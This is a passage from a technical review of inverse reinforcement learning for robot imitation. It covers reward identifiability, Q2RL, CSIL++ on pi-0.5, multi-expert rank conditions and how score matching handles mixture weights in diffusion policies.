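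In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) applied CSIL++, an updated version of CSIL, to pi-0.5. This large behaviour model is a large generative policy trained by behaviour cloning on many robot demonstrations. Reinforcement learning on billions of parameters would take too much computation, so they froze pi-0.5 and cloned a much smaller policy from the same demonstrations. The robot executes the average of the two policies' actions. The small policy provides the log-probability for the reward and is the only one that changes during reinforcement learning.

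Adding a learned correction to pi-0.5's action is more common than averaging, but it was less stable here. Scherer and colleagues suggest that a policy trained to predict corrections learns pi-0.5's errors instead of the expert's behaviour. Its log-probability then separates expert actions from others less clearly.

The experiments used six simulated manipulation tasks, with 200 demonstrations each and 500,000 steps of interaction. ResFit and Policy Decorator learn corrections from a task reward. XQC starts from the same small clone and demonstrations as CSIL++, but it uses the task reward and has no penalty for deviating from the clone. The table gives median success rates in percent. Its second column is for pi-0.5 trained on 2,000 demonstrations per task, without reinforcement learning.

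| Task | pi-0.5 | pi-0.5, 2,000 demos | CSIL++ | ResFit | Policy Decorator | XQC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square nut on peg | 84 | – | 96 | 96 | 96 | 82 |
| Coffee | 78 | 90 | 98 | 100 | 68 | 5 |
| Mug cleanup | 68 | 76 | 80 | 94 | 76 | 10 |
| Threading | 14 | 2 | 92 | 0 | 78 | 0 |
| Nut assembly | 22 | 54 | 27 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Hammer cleanup | 98 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 92 | 12 |

CSIL++ reached 90 percent on four tasks (five according to the abstract), and it was the only method that never fell below pi-0.5 on any of them during training. ResFit was clearly better on mug cleanup. ResFit's results on threading varied widely, with a median of zero and an upper quartile of 96 percent. On nut assembly, the longest task, using ten times as many demonstrations helped far more than any form of reinforcement learning.

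The comparison with XQC shows that the coherent reward and the penalty for leaving the clone together make a large difference, but it doesn't show how much each contributes. CSIL++ also didn't learn from demonstrations alone, because it used the simulator's success signal to end episodes. Since its rewards were always negative, it had the same incentive to finish quickly as the methods with a task reward.

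In one experiment, a real robot arm had to push a cube along a marked track with a rounded tool, from which the cube slips easily. CSIL++ nearly always succeeded after 50,000 steps, or about 28 minutes of interaction. Training pi-0.5 on 50,000 further steps of human demonstration raised its success rate only to about 50 percent. Scherer and colleagues warn that CSIL++ also reinforces the demonstrators' bad habits, such as hesitation.

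### Extracting Q-values for a real robot

Dodeja, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, take Q-values from the clone instead of a reward. Their method, Q2RL, uses the formula

Q(s,a) = V(s) + α log π(a|s) + αH(π).

The Q2RL formula agrees with the log-policy identity, Q(s,a) = V(s) + α log π(a|s), even though the identity has no entropy term, because the two use different definitions of V. In the identity, V is the soft value. Dodeja and colleagues define it as the policy's average Q, written V̄(s) = Σ π(a|s)Q(s,a). Averaging the identity over the policy's own actions gives V̄(s) = V(s) − αH(π), so the soft value is the average Q plus αH(π). For the driver with Q-values of −20 and −22 and α = 2, the average Q is −20.54 and αH is 1.16, which add up to the soft value of −19.37, up to rounding. Using the soft value in the Q2RL formula would count the entropy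 twice and overestimate both Q-values by 1.16.

The average Q has the practical advantage of being measurable, because it is the clone's expected return from a state. Dodeja and colleagues run the clone for 30 to 100 episodes, add up the task rewards it earns, and fit V̄ to the totals. The measured rewards determine the state-dependent offset, and log π gives the differences between actions.

Those differences are less reliable. The formula assumes that the clone is soft-optimal for its own expected returns, so the clone's most likely action always gets the highest Q, even where the clone usually fails. The method also sets α to 1 without measuring it. The task reward on the real robot is −1 per time step until success, so an action that is 2.7 times as likely as another is valued as if it saved one time step, or a tenth of a second, though nothing in the demonstrations supports that conversion.

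Q2RL reduces the harm from such errors by keeping the extracted Q-function frozen and training a copy of it on the robot's experience. At each step, the clone and a reinforcement-learning policy both propose an action. The frozen function scores the clone's proposal, the trained copy scores the policy's, and the robot executes the action with the higher score. In a test with clones that were deliberately not soft-optimal, performance dropped at first but recovered with further learning.

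The main comparison on a real robot arm was with IBRL, which also chooses between a clone and a learned policy but scores both with a single Q-function that starts random. Each task had 50 to 100 demonstrations, and a human operator signalled success. In the kitting task, the robot had to move parts from bins to a tray. The demonstrations had one part in each bin, but the test had two, in new positions. The table gives success rates in percent over 20 trials.

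| Task | Clone | IBRL | Q2RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg | 70 | 95 | 100 |
| Pick up and fit a pipe | 20 | 0 | 75 |
| Kitting | 35 | 0 | 70 |

Q2RL and IBRL differ by a single trial on the peg task, but the other differences are large. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours. In representative runs on the pipe task, the robot used the clone's actions to grasp and align the pipe, then switched to the learned policy to insert it.

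In simulation, when the demonstrations were available during reinforcement learning, IBRL succeeded 94 percent of the time on the square-nut task and Q2RL 81 percent. Without them, IBRL never succeeded, while Q2RL reached 76 percent from a clone that succeeded 58 percent of the time. Scoring the two proposals with separate Q-functions was critical to Q2RL's performance. Initializing the learned Q-function with the extracted values made little difference to the final success rate, but Dodeja and colleagues kept this step because it made early exploration safer.

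Q2RL needs the clone's log-probabilities and entropy, which Gaussian policies provide directly. For mixtures of Gaussians, Dodeja and colleagues use an upper bound on the entropy, which raises the frozen scores and so favours the clone's actions. Diffusion policies don't readily provide either quantity, so the method can't yet use them. CSIL++ avoids the same problem by cloning a second, simpler policy whose density it can compute.

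## What can fix the state-dependent part of the reward

Researchers disagree about whether the missing number for each state matters. Ji and colleagues mainly use the energy to compare actions within a state, and they treat the number as irrelevant there because it cancels. Chen and colleagues think a reliable reward requires it, and one of LFIRL's three stages estimates it. Cao and colleagues want to predict what experts will do in a new environment, where the missing number can completely change the prediction.

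### When "move" stops working

The two-state expert moves out of state 1 with probability 0.8 and stays in state 2 with probability 0.8, with γ = 0.5 and α = 1. Suppose "move" no longer changes the state, though the expert can still choose it and still receives its reward. How often will the expert now choose "stay" in state 1?

Both actions lead to the same place, so their future values cancel and only the immediate rewards matter. If the reward is log π, the answer is still 0.200. If moving has zero reward, the answer is 0.284, because this expert used to move partly to reach the better state 2, which it can no longer do. If staying has zero reward, the answer is 0.059. This expert gains 2.77 from each move out of state 1 and used to lose the same amount by returning, but now it can collect the 2.77 repeatedly without leaving.

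The general formula for consistent rewards shows how far the predictions can spread. Subtracting the reward for moving from the reward for staying gives

log-odds of choosing "stay" in state 1 = −1.386 + 0.5[V(2) − V(1)].

V(2) − V(1) can be any number, so for every probability between 0 and 1 there is a consistent reward that predicts it. Raising both values by the same amount only adds a constant to the reward, so the disagreement in this example is entirely due to V(2) − V(1), which is 0 for log π, 0.92 if moving earns zero, and −2.77 if staying earns zero.

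### Rules for choosing one consistent reward

One simple rule is to take the smallest reward. Among all the rewards that fit the policy, Belomestny and colleagues choose the one that minimises

Σ ρ(s,a) {α log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')]}²

over V. The weights ρ(s,a) add up to one, and the analyst chooses them. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, so V comes from a set of linear equations. LFIRL's offset penalty and a very weak IQ-Learn penalty follow the same rule, with weights that depend on the training data.

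With equal weights, the rule sets V(2) − V(1) to 0.55 and predicts that the expert will choose "stay" in state 1 with probability 0.248. Weighting by the expert's long-run frequencies gives the same prediction, because the two least-squares rewards differ only by a constant. But the prediction falls to 0.130 if the two "stay" pairs count ten times as much as the two "move" pairs. If the "stay" pairs get all the weight, the smallest reward gives zero for staying, and the prediction is 0.059. Setting an anchor action's reward to zero is therefore the same as using least squares with all the weight on that action.

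Belomestny and colleagues prove rates of convergence to the least-squares reward. With more data, the estimate approaches the reward that the rule would select if the policy were known exactly, which may be far from the reward the expert is pursuing. Their error bound also grows with the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, so the guarantee weakens as the weights approach an anchor.

In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) consider an analyst who must deploy a policy in a new environment, perhaps with a limit on a quantity such as fuel use, and has only the demonstrations to go on. Many methods pick an arbitrary reward consistent with the demonstrations, which may be the wrong one. A more cautious method chooses the policy that does least badly under the most unfavourable consistent reward, but this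 can be too conservative and hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli prefer the policy that does best on average over a bounded set of consistent rewards.

For any one reward, a policy's shortfall is the best achievable value minus the policy's own value. The best achievable value does not depend on which policy the analyst deploys, so minimising the average shortfall means maximising the policy's average value. Because a policy's value is linear in the reward, this average equals its value under the average reward, called the *centroid*. The analyst can therefore find the policy by maximising value under the centroid alone.

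The average depends on which rewards the analyst includes. One option is to average all the rewards that fit the two-state expert and lie between −1 and 1 for every state and action. A soft-optimal agent with this average reward would choose "stay" in state 1 with probability 0.223 after "move" breaks. With limits of −3 and 3, the probability is 0.280. The expert's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either pair of limits.

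Lazzati and Metelli object to this kind of uniform average for another reason. They show that if rewards are drawn uniformly from such a cube, some policies are optimal more often than others, so the uniform prior favours those policies before the analyst has seen any demonstrations. They replace the cube with a set that gives every policy the same volume of rewards, and derive a formula for the centroid.

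This makes the prior neutral about which policy the expert will demonstrate. But once the analyst knows the policy, the prediction depends on how the prior distributes its weight over the rewards consistent with that policy, which equal volumes do not determine. The centroid is a reasonable compromise for someone who has to act, but it adds no information about the expert.

### What centring removes and what it adds

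Ji and colleagues use a different approach to obtain a reward for training new policies. They draw 16 reference actions from a standard normal distribution, average their energies, and subtract the energy of the chosen action from that average:

centred reward = average of E(s,a') over reference actions − E(s,a).

The energy is −Q/α plus an unknown offset c(s), which is the same in both terms and cancels. The soft value V(s) cancels as well, which leaves

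centred reward = log π(a|s) + B(s),

where B(s) is minus the average of log π(a'|s) over the reference actions. Centring therefore removes an arbitrary function of the state and puts a known one in its place.

Since log π is already a consistent reward, adding B(s) is harmless only if B(s) is potential shaping. It usually isn't, because B(s) is the same for every action, while a shaping term normally varies with the next state. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that a state-only offset can change the optimal policy. They present centring as the remedy, but B(s) is itself such an offset.

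For the original two-state expert, with the two actions as the reference, B is 0.92 in both states. Because B is constant, it doesn't change the soft-optimal policy. If the expert instead stays in state 2 with probability 0.99 rather than 0.8, and still leaves state 1 with probability 0.8, B remains 0.92 in state 1 but rises to 2.31 in state 2. A soft-optimal policy for the centred reward then leaves state 1 with probability 0.89, compared with the expert's 0.80.

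B(s) is largest where the expert's choices are furthest from the reference distribution. With a uniform reference, centring therefore adds reward in states where the expert is decisive. This may help a robot, because it resembles CSIL's incentive to return to familiar states. Subtracting the energy's soft value instead of its average would give exactly log π, but computing the soft value requires the partition function.

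### Rewards that depend only on the state

Another way to reduce the ambiguity is to assume that the reward depends on the state but not on the action. For the two-state expert, staying and moving must then earn the same reward in state 1, which requires V(2) − V(1) = 2.77. The same condition in state 2 gives the same difference. The reward is therefore determined up to a constant, and it is 2.77 higher in state 2 than in state 1. If "move" breaks, the expert has no reason to prefer either action, so the predicted probability of choosing "stay" is 0.5.

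The table collects the predictions. All of these rewards lead to the same policy while "move" works.

| How the analyst chooses the reward | V(2) − V(1) | Probability of "stay" in state 1 after "move" breaks |
|---|---|---|
| "Stay" earns zero | −2.77 | 0.059 |
| Least squares, "stay" pairs count ten times as much | −1.02 | 0.130 |
| log π, or log π plus a constant (centring) | 0 | 0.200 |
| Average of consistent rewards between −1 and 1 | 0.27 | 0.223 |
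| Least squares, equal weights | 0.55 | 0.248 |
| Average of consistent rewards between −3 and 3 | 0.89 | 0.280 |
| "Move" earns zero | 0.92 | 0.284 |
| Reward depends only on the state | 2.77 | 0.500 |

Observed behaviour can contradict the assumption of a state-only reward, but not the assumption of an anchor action. The manager in the bus example replaces 5 percent of medium-mileage engines each month and 20 percent of high-mileage ones. At both levels, running the engine leads to high mileage and replacing it leads to low mileage. If the reward did not depend on the action, only the next state would matter to the choice, and the two replacement rates would have to be equal. The rates differ, so no state-only reward fits this manager, as we would expect given that replacing an engine costs money.

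Even if we correctly assume that the reward depends only on the state, the expert's policy may not determine it. On a chessboard where every move changes the colour of the square, an agent cannot choose to spend more time on white, so a bonus for all white squares would not affect its behaviour. In general, the policy determines a state-only reward up to a constant if only constant functions of the state have an expected next-step value that does not depend on the action. The chessboard fails this condition because a function equal to 1 on white squares and 0 on black ones is not constant, but its next value is the same for every move.

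### The conditions adversarial inverse reinforcement learning needs

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine introduced in 2018, tries to learn the split between the reward and the soft value. It builds its classifier from a score with the form

f(s,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

g is meant to become the reward and h the soft value, and Kang works out when this happens. Ideally, training ends when the learner behaves exactly like the expert, so the classifier can do no better than guess. At that point, taking α = 1, f equals log π(a|s), which is the soft advantage and could also be obtained by behaviour cloning. Recovering the reward requires a further argument about how to divide f into its parts.

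If the true reward depends only on the state and each action has one certain outcome, then log π(a|s) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s). Setting this equal to f and rearranging gives

[g(s) − r(s)] − [h(s) − V(s)] + γ[h(s') − V(s')] = 0.

For a fixed s, the first two brackets are fixed, so h − V must be equal at any two states that the expert can reach from s in one step. If chains of such pairs connect all the states, h − V is constant everywhere, and g equals the true reward up to a constant.

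Kang's proof needs four conditions, and each of them rules out a different failure:

- *The reward depends only on the state.* If g may also depend on the action, any shaping term can move from h into g without changing f, and the full ambiguity returns.
- *Transitions are deterministic.* Otherwise f depends on which next state happens to occur, while log π(a|s) does not, so the two generally cannot be equal. Some later methods replace h(s') with its expected value under a learned transition model. This repairs the equation but does not guarantee a unique solution.
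- *Shared predecessors link all the states, and every state can be reached in one step from some other state or itself.* The chessboard fails this condition because no square has both white and black successors.
- *Training reaches the exact equilibrium.* If the learner has not matched the expert, f also reflects the learner's current policy, and the argument does not start.

Kang returns to anchor actions for the rest of the lecture note because they allow rewards that depend on the action and do not need deterministic transitions. A wrong anchor still fits the demonstrations perfectly, whereas a wrong state-only assumption often leaves a visible misfit that can reveal the mistake. With neural networks and limited data, though, an analyst may struggle to tell that misfit from incomplete training.

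### Deadlines, few changes and few features

A known deadline can reveal more of the reward. If the expert has nothing to gain after the deadline, its action probabilities at the last decision give the differences in immediate reward. For the two-state expert, the last choice in state 1 would have the same probabilities as it does after "move" breaks. Earlier choices would then show how much the expert values the future.

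Cao and colleagues prove that this can determine the whole reward up to a constant if the reward at the deadline is known. The reward must stay the same over time, the expert must be able to reach every state in the same number of steps, and different sequences of actions must produce sufficiently varied patterns of visits. The chessboard doesn't meet these conditions either, because after a given number of moves every reachable square has the same colour.

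If the reward changes over time, the ambiguity is much larger, with one unknown number for each state at each step. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, look for the reward that changes least often among those consistent with the policy. Their algorithm works backwards from the deadline, extending the period over which a single reward can explain the policy, and starts a new period when no single reward fits. They prove that the algorithm finds the fewest possible changes and runs in polynomial time.

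This *sparsity prior* is plausible for a driver whose priorities change when the school term starts, but less so for one who gets gradually hungrier. The solution may also not be unique. If a period lasts only one step, the unknown number for each state is as unconstrained as before, and the algorithm returns one of the rewards that fit.

Shehab and colleagues also consider a *rank prior*, which assumes that the rewards at all times are weighted sums of a few features. The analyst does not know these features in advance and looks for the fewest that can explain the policy. Minimising rank exactly is hard, so they use a convex approximation. They report that rewards recovered with these priors transfer better in gridworld tests than those from existing methods. The priors are more informative than a rule such as least squares when the analyst has reason to believe them, but the demonstrations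 alone do not justify preferring a simple reward to a complicated one.

### Observing the expert in two settings

The remaining option is to collect more data. Records of outcomes can fix the level of the reward directly. Without them, behaviour in a second setting may be enough. In the two-state example, if the analyst could observe the same expert after "move" breaks, the probability of staying would give V(2) − V(1), and only a constant would still need to be normalised.

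Cao and colleagues turn this into a general result. Suppose two experts share a reward and a temperature but have different discount factors or face different transitions. Each policy gives an expression for the same reward, and setting the two expressions equal gives

α log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s')] = α log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s')].

With n states and k actions, there are nk linear equations in 2n unknowns, the two soft values of each state. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding a constant to the reward changes neither policy. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is determined up to this constant if the two settings are *value-distinguishing*, meaning that the equations leave no other freedom.

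That condition is hard to check as stated. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an equivalent one that a computer can check. The reward is determined up to a constant if and only if the matrix of the equations' coefficients has rank 2n − 1, where the rank is the number of independent equations. In the two-state example, combining the original environment with the one where "move" is broken gives a rank of 3, which is 2 × 2 − 1, so the two policies together determine the reward up to a constant.

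The condition is simpler when the two experts differ only in their discount factors. The differences between a fixed reference action's transition matrix and those of the other actions, stacked together, must have rank n − 1. The same condition determines a state-only reward from a single expert. In both cases, it rules out every non-constant function of the state whose expected next value does not depend on the action.

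Rolland and colleagues tested the condition on simulated experts in a 10-by-10 grid, where a random move sometimes replaced the one the expert chose. They recovered an action-dependent reward up to a constant from experts at two noise levels, 0.2 and 0.4, and also from experts with two different discount factors at a single noise level.

But a matrix with the right rank can still be of little use. Suppose the analyst in the two-state example wants to know whether moving or staying earns zero. After "move" breaks, the two rewards predict probabilities of 0.284 and 0.059, and about 16 observed choices in state 1 would separate them by two standard errors. If the second setting instead changes only γ, from 0.50 to 0.51, the rank is again 3, but the predictions differ by only 0.006, and separating them would take nearly 20,000 choices.

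Cao and colleagues warn that when the equations are nearly dependent, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward. Errors in the transition probabilities can also make a matrix appear to have full rank when it does not. To guard against this, Rolland and colleagues use the matrix's smallest singular value, excluding the one that the free constant always makes zero. If this value is large enough relative to the error in the transitions, the true matrix must have the required rank.

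The approach also requires the two experts to have the same reward. A driver who moves to another city faces new roads but may also have a new job and different priorities. Finding two people who share a reward but have different, known discount factors seems harder, since a discount factor cannot be inferred from a single policy. A change in the environment that affects one expert, such as a road closure, is a more realistic source of data.

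### When the unknown part doesn't matter

Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes an *exogenous* variable, one that changes on its own and that no action affects, then no number of experts can determine the reward, even up to a constant. Suppose the state includes the weather. A driver who loves sunshine and one who is indifferent to it will behave the same way, because neither can change the weather, so their behavior doesn't reveal how much they value sunshine.

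Predicting behaviour does not require closing this gap, as long as every reward consistent with the observed experts gives the same policy in the new environment. Rolland and colleagues have a rank test for this as well. Adding the equations for a third environment also adds n unknowns, its soft values. If the rank rises by exactly n, the new equations only determine those values, so a third expert would reveal nothing new about the reward, and the first two are enough to predict the third expert's policy. If the rank rises by more than n, some reward consistent with the first two experts gives the wrong policy in the third environment.

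One experiment tested this in a windy grid with 400 states, each combining the agent's position and the wind direction. Observing four experts, each facing a different distribution of wind, was not enough to identify the true reward, but a policy trained on the recovered reward was optimal under a wind distribution that none of the experts had faced. Observing more than four experts gave no further information.

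A second experiment used a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. The firm's capital and productivity could each take 20 values, so there were again 400 states. Observing firms at two levels of volatility gave a rank of 552, below the 799 needed to recover the reward. But the rank test showed that these observations were enough to predict investment at a much higher volatility.

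Restricting the form of the reward helped even more. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, remaining capital and investment), the same observations determined it exactly, with no free constant.

These experiments test transfer because they compare policies in an environment that the observed experts did not face. But all the experts are soft-optimal by construction, and the method uses their exact policies and the full transition tables. The experiments do not test whether estimates from a few hundred human demonstrations would retain enough information.

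### What the robot experiments test

Ji and colleagues tested centring by training new policies on two simulated RoboMimic tasks, fitting a nut on a peg and passing a hammer between two arms. They ran a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for 200,000 steps with each of several rewards. With a sparse reward for success, early learning was slow and noisy. With the raw energy, the agents stopped improving early. With the centred energy, they did nearly as well as with a detailed reward written by the task's designers. Adding the sparse reward to the centred energy gave the best results.

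The raw energy's poor performance makes sense, because its offset c(s) is arbitrary and can attract a learner to states unrelated to the task. Even without the offset, a Q-function is the wrong reward, because it equals α log π plus V(s), and V(s) is a bonus that depends only on the state. For the two-state expert with zero reward for moving, using the exact Q-function as the reward would raise the probability of moving out of state 1 from 0.80 to 0.86.

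It is less clear why centring works. Ji and colleagues say that it encourages progress by basing the reward on transitions between states, but their formula uses only the current state and action, not the state that follows. Another possible explanation is the bonus for states where the expert is decisive. Comparing the centred energy with log π from a policy whose density is easy to compute would show whether this bonus helps. With the recovered reward, the final success rate on the peg task was 95.3 percent, which matched but did not exceed that of EnergyFlow's imitation policy.

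In a different test, Chen and colleagues removed the offset b(s) from LFIRL. Performance fell on every task they tried, including the mazes, the kitchen, the pen and the T-shaped block. They conclude that calibrating the offset is necessary for a reliable reward.

In theory, removing b(s) should not change the best policy, because a wrong offset changes LFIRL's reward only by potential shaping. The drop in performance must therefore come from something outside the theory. Without b(s), the reward can jump erratically from one state to the next, which makes it harder to fit with a network and harder to learn a policy from. LFIRL also clips extreme rewards, so the shaping terms may no longer cancel. And if an episode ends at a state with a non-zero offset, the last shaping term is never cancelled, which can change which policy is best. These are good practical reasons to calibrate the offset,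 but they don't show that the calibrated offset is the expert's.

Chen and colleagues describe LFIRL's reward signals as transferable, but they evaluated the trained policies in the original environments. Ji and colleagues did the same when they compared raw and centred energy. In an unchanged environment, every consistent reward has the same soft-optimal policy, so success there cannot show that a method has recovered the right one.

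A test of transfer could use a robot simulator and several known rewards that lead to the same soft-optimal policy, like the rewards in the two-state table. Every method would receive demonstrations from that policy. The researchers would then change the dynamics, for example by making an object heavier or disabling a joint, and compute what an expert with each true reward would do. A method that uses only the demonstrations must recover the same reward whichever true reward the expert has, so it can't be right for all of the experts. The test would show how often the recovered reward suits realistic tasks, and whether demonstrations from a second environment correct the mistakes.

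Researchers don't know people's true reward but can observe their later behaviour. They could fit a separate reward with each of four methods (an anchor action, least squares, a state-only reward and log π) to the routes drivers take before a bridge closes, and then compare each reward's predictions with the routes the same drivers take afterwards.

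## Whether score estimates hold away from the demonstrated actions

A network learns the score from the expert's actions, but a reward function must also assign values to actions the expert avoids. A new policy will take such actions while it trains, and a changed environment may rule out the expert's usual choice. The soft value V(s) also depends on them, because computing it requires summing exp(Q/α) over every possible action. Researchers disagree about how far a score learned from demonstrations can be trusted for these actions.

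If the expert's actions form a single cluster, the problem is ordinary extrapolation. Of 10,000 steering angles recorded from the steady driver, on average fewer than one lies more than four standard deviations from the mean. The network's slopes beyond that point are extrapolated, but a smooth network will probably continue the trend, which is correct in this case. Extrapolation is much riskier when the actions form separate clusters.

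### Two clusters of actions

Suppose a driver passes an obstacle on the left 90 percent of the time and on the right 10 percent of the time. The action a is the car's sideways position in metres. Passes on the left cluster around −3 and passes on the right around 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The clusters have the same shape, so the density at the left peak is nine times the density at the right peak, and

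Q(s,−3) − Q(s,3) = α ln 9 ≈ 2.2α.

This is roughly what the driver would lose if roadworks closed the left side.

The score is −4(a + 3) near the left peak and −4(a − 3) near the right peak, and neither expression depends on the 90/10 split. Elsewhere, the score is an average of the two expressions, weighted by the probability that action a belongs to each cluster. That probability is almost exactly 0 or 1 except near the midpoint, where the score jumps from about −12 to about 12. The jump is centred at 0.09 for this driver, but would be centred at 0 for a driver who used both sides equally. Multiplying this shift of 0.09 by the height of the jump, 24, gives 2.2, so the whole difference in Q comes from the position of the jump.

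The demonstrations contain almost no information about that position, because each cluster's density at the midpoint is e⁻¹⁸ (about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸) of its peak. The two drivers' scores differ by more than 1 only between about −0.13 and 0.22, and the first driver's car would be in that strip about once in 200 million passes. A network that gave both sides the same Q would have an average squared error of about 2 × 10⁻⁷, while the average squared score is 4, so training would not correct the mistake.

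Yet the gap is easy to estimate by counting. In 1,000 passes, about 100 are on the right, which gives the gap with a standard error of about 0.1α. Maximum likelihood uses these counts because the partition function makes the density integrate to one, so more probability on the left means less on the right. Score matching has this *mode blindness* because it avoids computing the partition function.

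### What fills the gap

Wenliang, Sutherland and colleagues (2019) note in *Learning Deep Kernels for Exponential Family Densities* that score matching is "completely blind" to the relative size of two clusters if no density connects them. If some density does connect them, the method gives the right answer with unlimited data, but with few or no samples between the clusters it generally has too little evidence.

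The relative heights in the fitted model can depend on the kernel and the regularisation as well as the data. In a simplified version of their kernel-based model, Wenliang and colleagues found that when one of two clusters has a share w of the data, the fitted ratio between them is about exp(K(w − ½)) instead of w/(1 − w). K depends on the number of dimensions, the width of the kernel and the strength of the regularisation. For w = 0.9 the ratio should be 9, but K = 1 gives 1.5 and K = 20 gives about 3,000. Deep networks have no such simple formula, but their architecture and training settings will have a similar influence.

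This problem can affect both of the main score-based methods for robots. To prove that EnergyFlow's energy equals −Q/α plus a state-dependent offset, Ji and colleagues integrate the score "along any path" between two actions. A soft-optimal expert with a finite Q gives every action some density, so in theory a path always exists, but an accurate integral also needs demonstrations along it. In the driver's case, misplacing the jump in the score by one centimetre changes the estimated gap in Q by 0.24α. Ji and colleagues' bound on preference errors is the largest score error times the distance between the actions. The peaks are 6 metres apart, so the bound guarantees the right ranking only if the score error stays below 0.37 along the whole line, including the stretch where the score jumps by 24.

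Chen and colleagues state that matching the score recovers Q up to one offset per state, but their proof covers only a connected neighbourhood of actions where the score is reliable. If the reliable actions form two separate clusters, each cluster has its own unknown offset. LFIRL's calibration network b(s) takes only the state as input, so it adds the same number to both clusters and can't correct the difference between them.

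This kind of error does more damage than a wrong state-dependent offset, which does not change the policy. Giving both sides the same Q changes the soft-optimal policy from 90–10 to 50–50. If the Q-values on the left are correct, V(s) is also too high by 0.59α, and this error carries over to the reward of every action that leads to s.

As a workaround, Wenliang and colleagues suggest finding the clusters first, fitting each one separately, and weighting them by their sample counts. This would work for the driver. They warn that it may be difficult in high dimensions, when samples are sparse but the clusters are not fully separate. With a policy, the cluster proportions also change with the state, and a robot may visit any exact state only once, so the analyst would need a classifier that predicts the cluster from the state, much like the classifiers used for discrete actions.

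### Noise that joins the clusters

People usually reply that diffusion policies train on both clean and noisy actions. Noise widens each cluster without changing its share of the actions, and enough noise makes the clusters overlap. The table shows how the driver's two clusters change as the standard deviation of the noise, σ, increases.

| Noise σ (metres) | Cluster's density at the midpoint, relative to its peak | Slope within a cluster, relative to the true slope | Gap between −3 and 3 in the noisy log-density |
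|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000000015 | 100% | 2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 50% | 2.20 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 20% | 2.20 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 6% | 2.08 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 3% | 1.39 |

At σ = 2, many training examples fall near the midpoint. Nine out of ten noisy actions at 0 started on the left, so the added noise usually points to the right. Denoising score matching trains the network to predict that noise, and the correct average is 1.13 in units of σ. It would be zero if the driver used both sides equally. The average now depends on the proportions, and the network can learn it from ordinary examples.

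Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues developed this reply into a theory in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (July 2026). Their *sensitivity index* is the smallest value of the ratio between the score-matching loss, averaged over all noise levels, and the squared error in a cluster's weight (its share of the data). When the index is large, a low loss guarantees an accurate weight. For two round Gaussian clusters of equal width, they prove a lower bound on the index that holds in any number of dimensions. If the clusters are nine standard deviations apart, the squared error in the weight is at most a few times the loss.

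Dennehy and colleagues also tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, 40 percent ones and 60 percent eights, which a neural network had compressed. They trained a diffusion model on this mixture, generated new samples, and used a classifier to count the ones. The estimated share of ones was within 1 percent of the true share, in relative terms. When they changed the noise schedule so that the index fell by a factor of ten, the relative error rose to 31 percent. If the digits were actions with clusters of equal shape, the true gap in Q between eights and ones would be 0.41α. A 31 percent error would change the estimated gap to 0.96α if the ones were undercounted, or to −0.10α if they were overcounted.

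The samples from the altered schedule looked about as good as the others. In a separate test with Gaussian clusters and an exact score, poor schedules distorted the clusters' weights but left their positions and shapes accurate. A robot policy could likewise produce sensible movements but choose between two ways of doing a task in the wrong proportions. The risk is greatest with samplers that take few denoising steps.

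A result for a different model, mixed linear regression, supports the same conclusion. In this model, each observation follows one of two lines with opposite slopes, and the analyst knows neither the slopes nor the share of observations on each line. Luo and Hashemi (2026) prove in *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* that at any fixed noise level, the training signal for the shares approaches zero as the lines move apart. But score matching over the whole range of noise levels is as accurate as maximum likelihood in large samples, provided the highest noise level drowns out the original data.

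### Accurate samples, inaccurate energies

OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato seem to disagree in *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (January 2026). They accept that a model may get the clusters' proportions right at high noise, where the clusters overlap, but argue that it can still get them wrong at intermediate noise levels, where the clusters remain apart. They say this blindness to proportions "may persist" because the training loss averages over all noise levels.

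OuYang and colleagues mainly tested their method on mixtures of 40 Gaussian clusters with known densities, in up to 128 dimensions. Unlike Dennehy and colleagues, they examined the energies as well as the samples. Plain score matching produced good samples, which in 128 dimensions were closer to the true samples than those from their own method, with a measured distance of 2.0 compared with 3.5. But its energies were much worse at identifying the noise level that a sample came from, with a loss of 384 compared with 4.4 for their method.

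The figure of 384 overstates the problem for our purposes because score matching also leaves an arbitrary constant in the energy at each noise level. That constant would distort this check but wouldn't affect how the energy ranks actions at any one level. A more relevant experiment combined two models of Gaussian mixtures through their learned densities. Models trained with the new method preserved the correct proportion of samples in each region much better.

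The two results are compatible. A diffusion policy starts generating an action at high noise, where the score steers about 90 percent of the samples to the left. By the time the noise is low, each sample is already inside one cluster, and the policy needs only the local slope. Reading Q from a low-noise energy requires comparing the two peaks at low noise, which sampling never does.

The theorem of Dennehy and colleagues also assumes that the learned scores at all noise levels belong to one mixture with one set of weights. Luo and Hashemi's model satisfies this by construction, but a neural network that takes the noise level as an input could represent a 90–10 split at high noise and a 50–50 split at low noise with almost no increase in its loss. EnergyFlow evaluates its energy close to the lowest noise level and LFIRL fits Q to low-noise scores, so the warning from OuYang and colleagues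 is more relevant to recovering a reward than the reassurance about samples.

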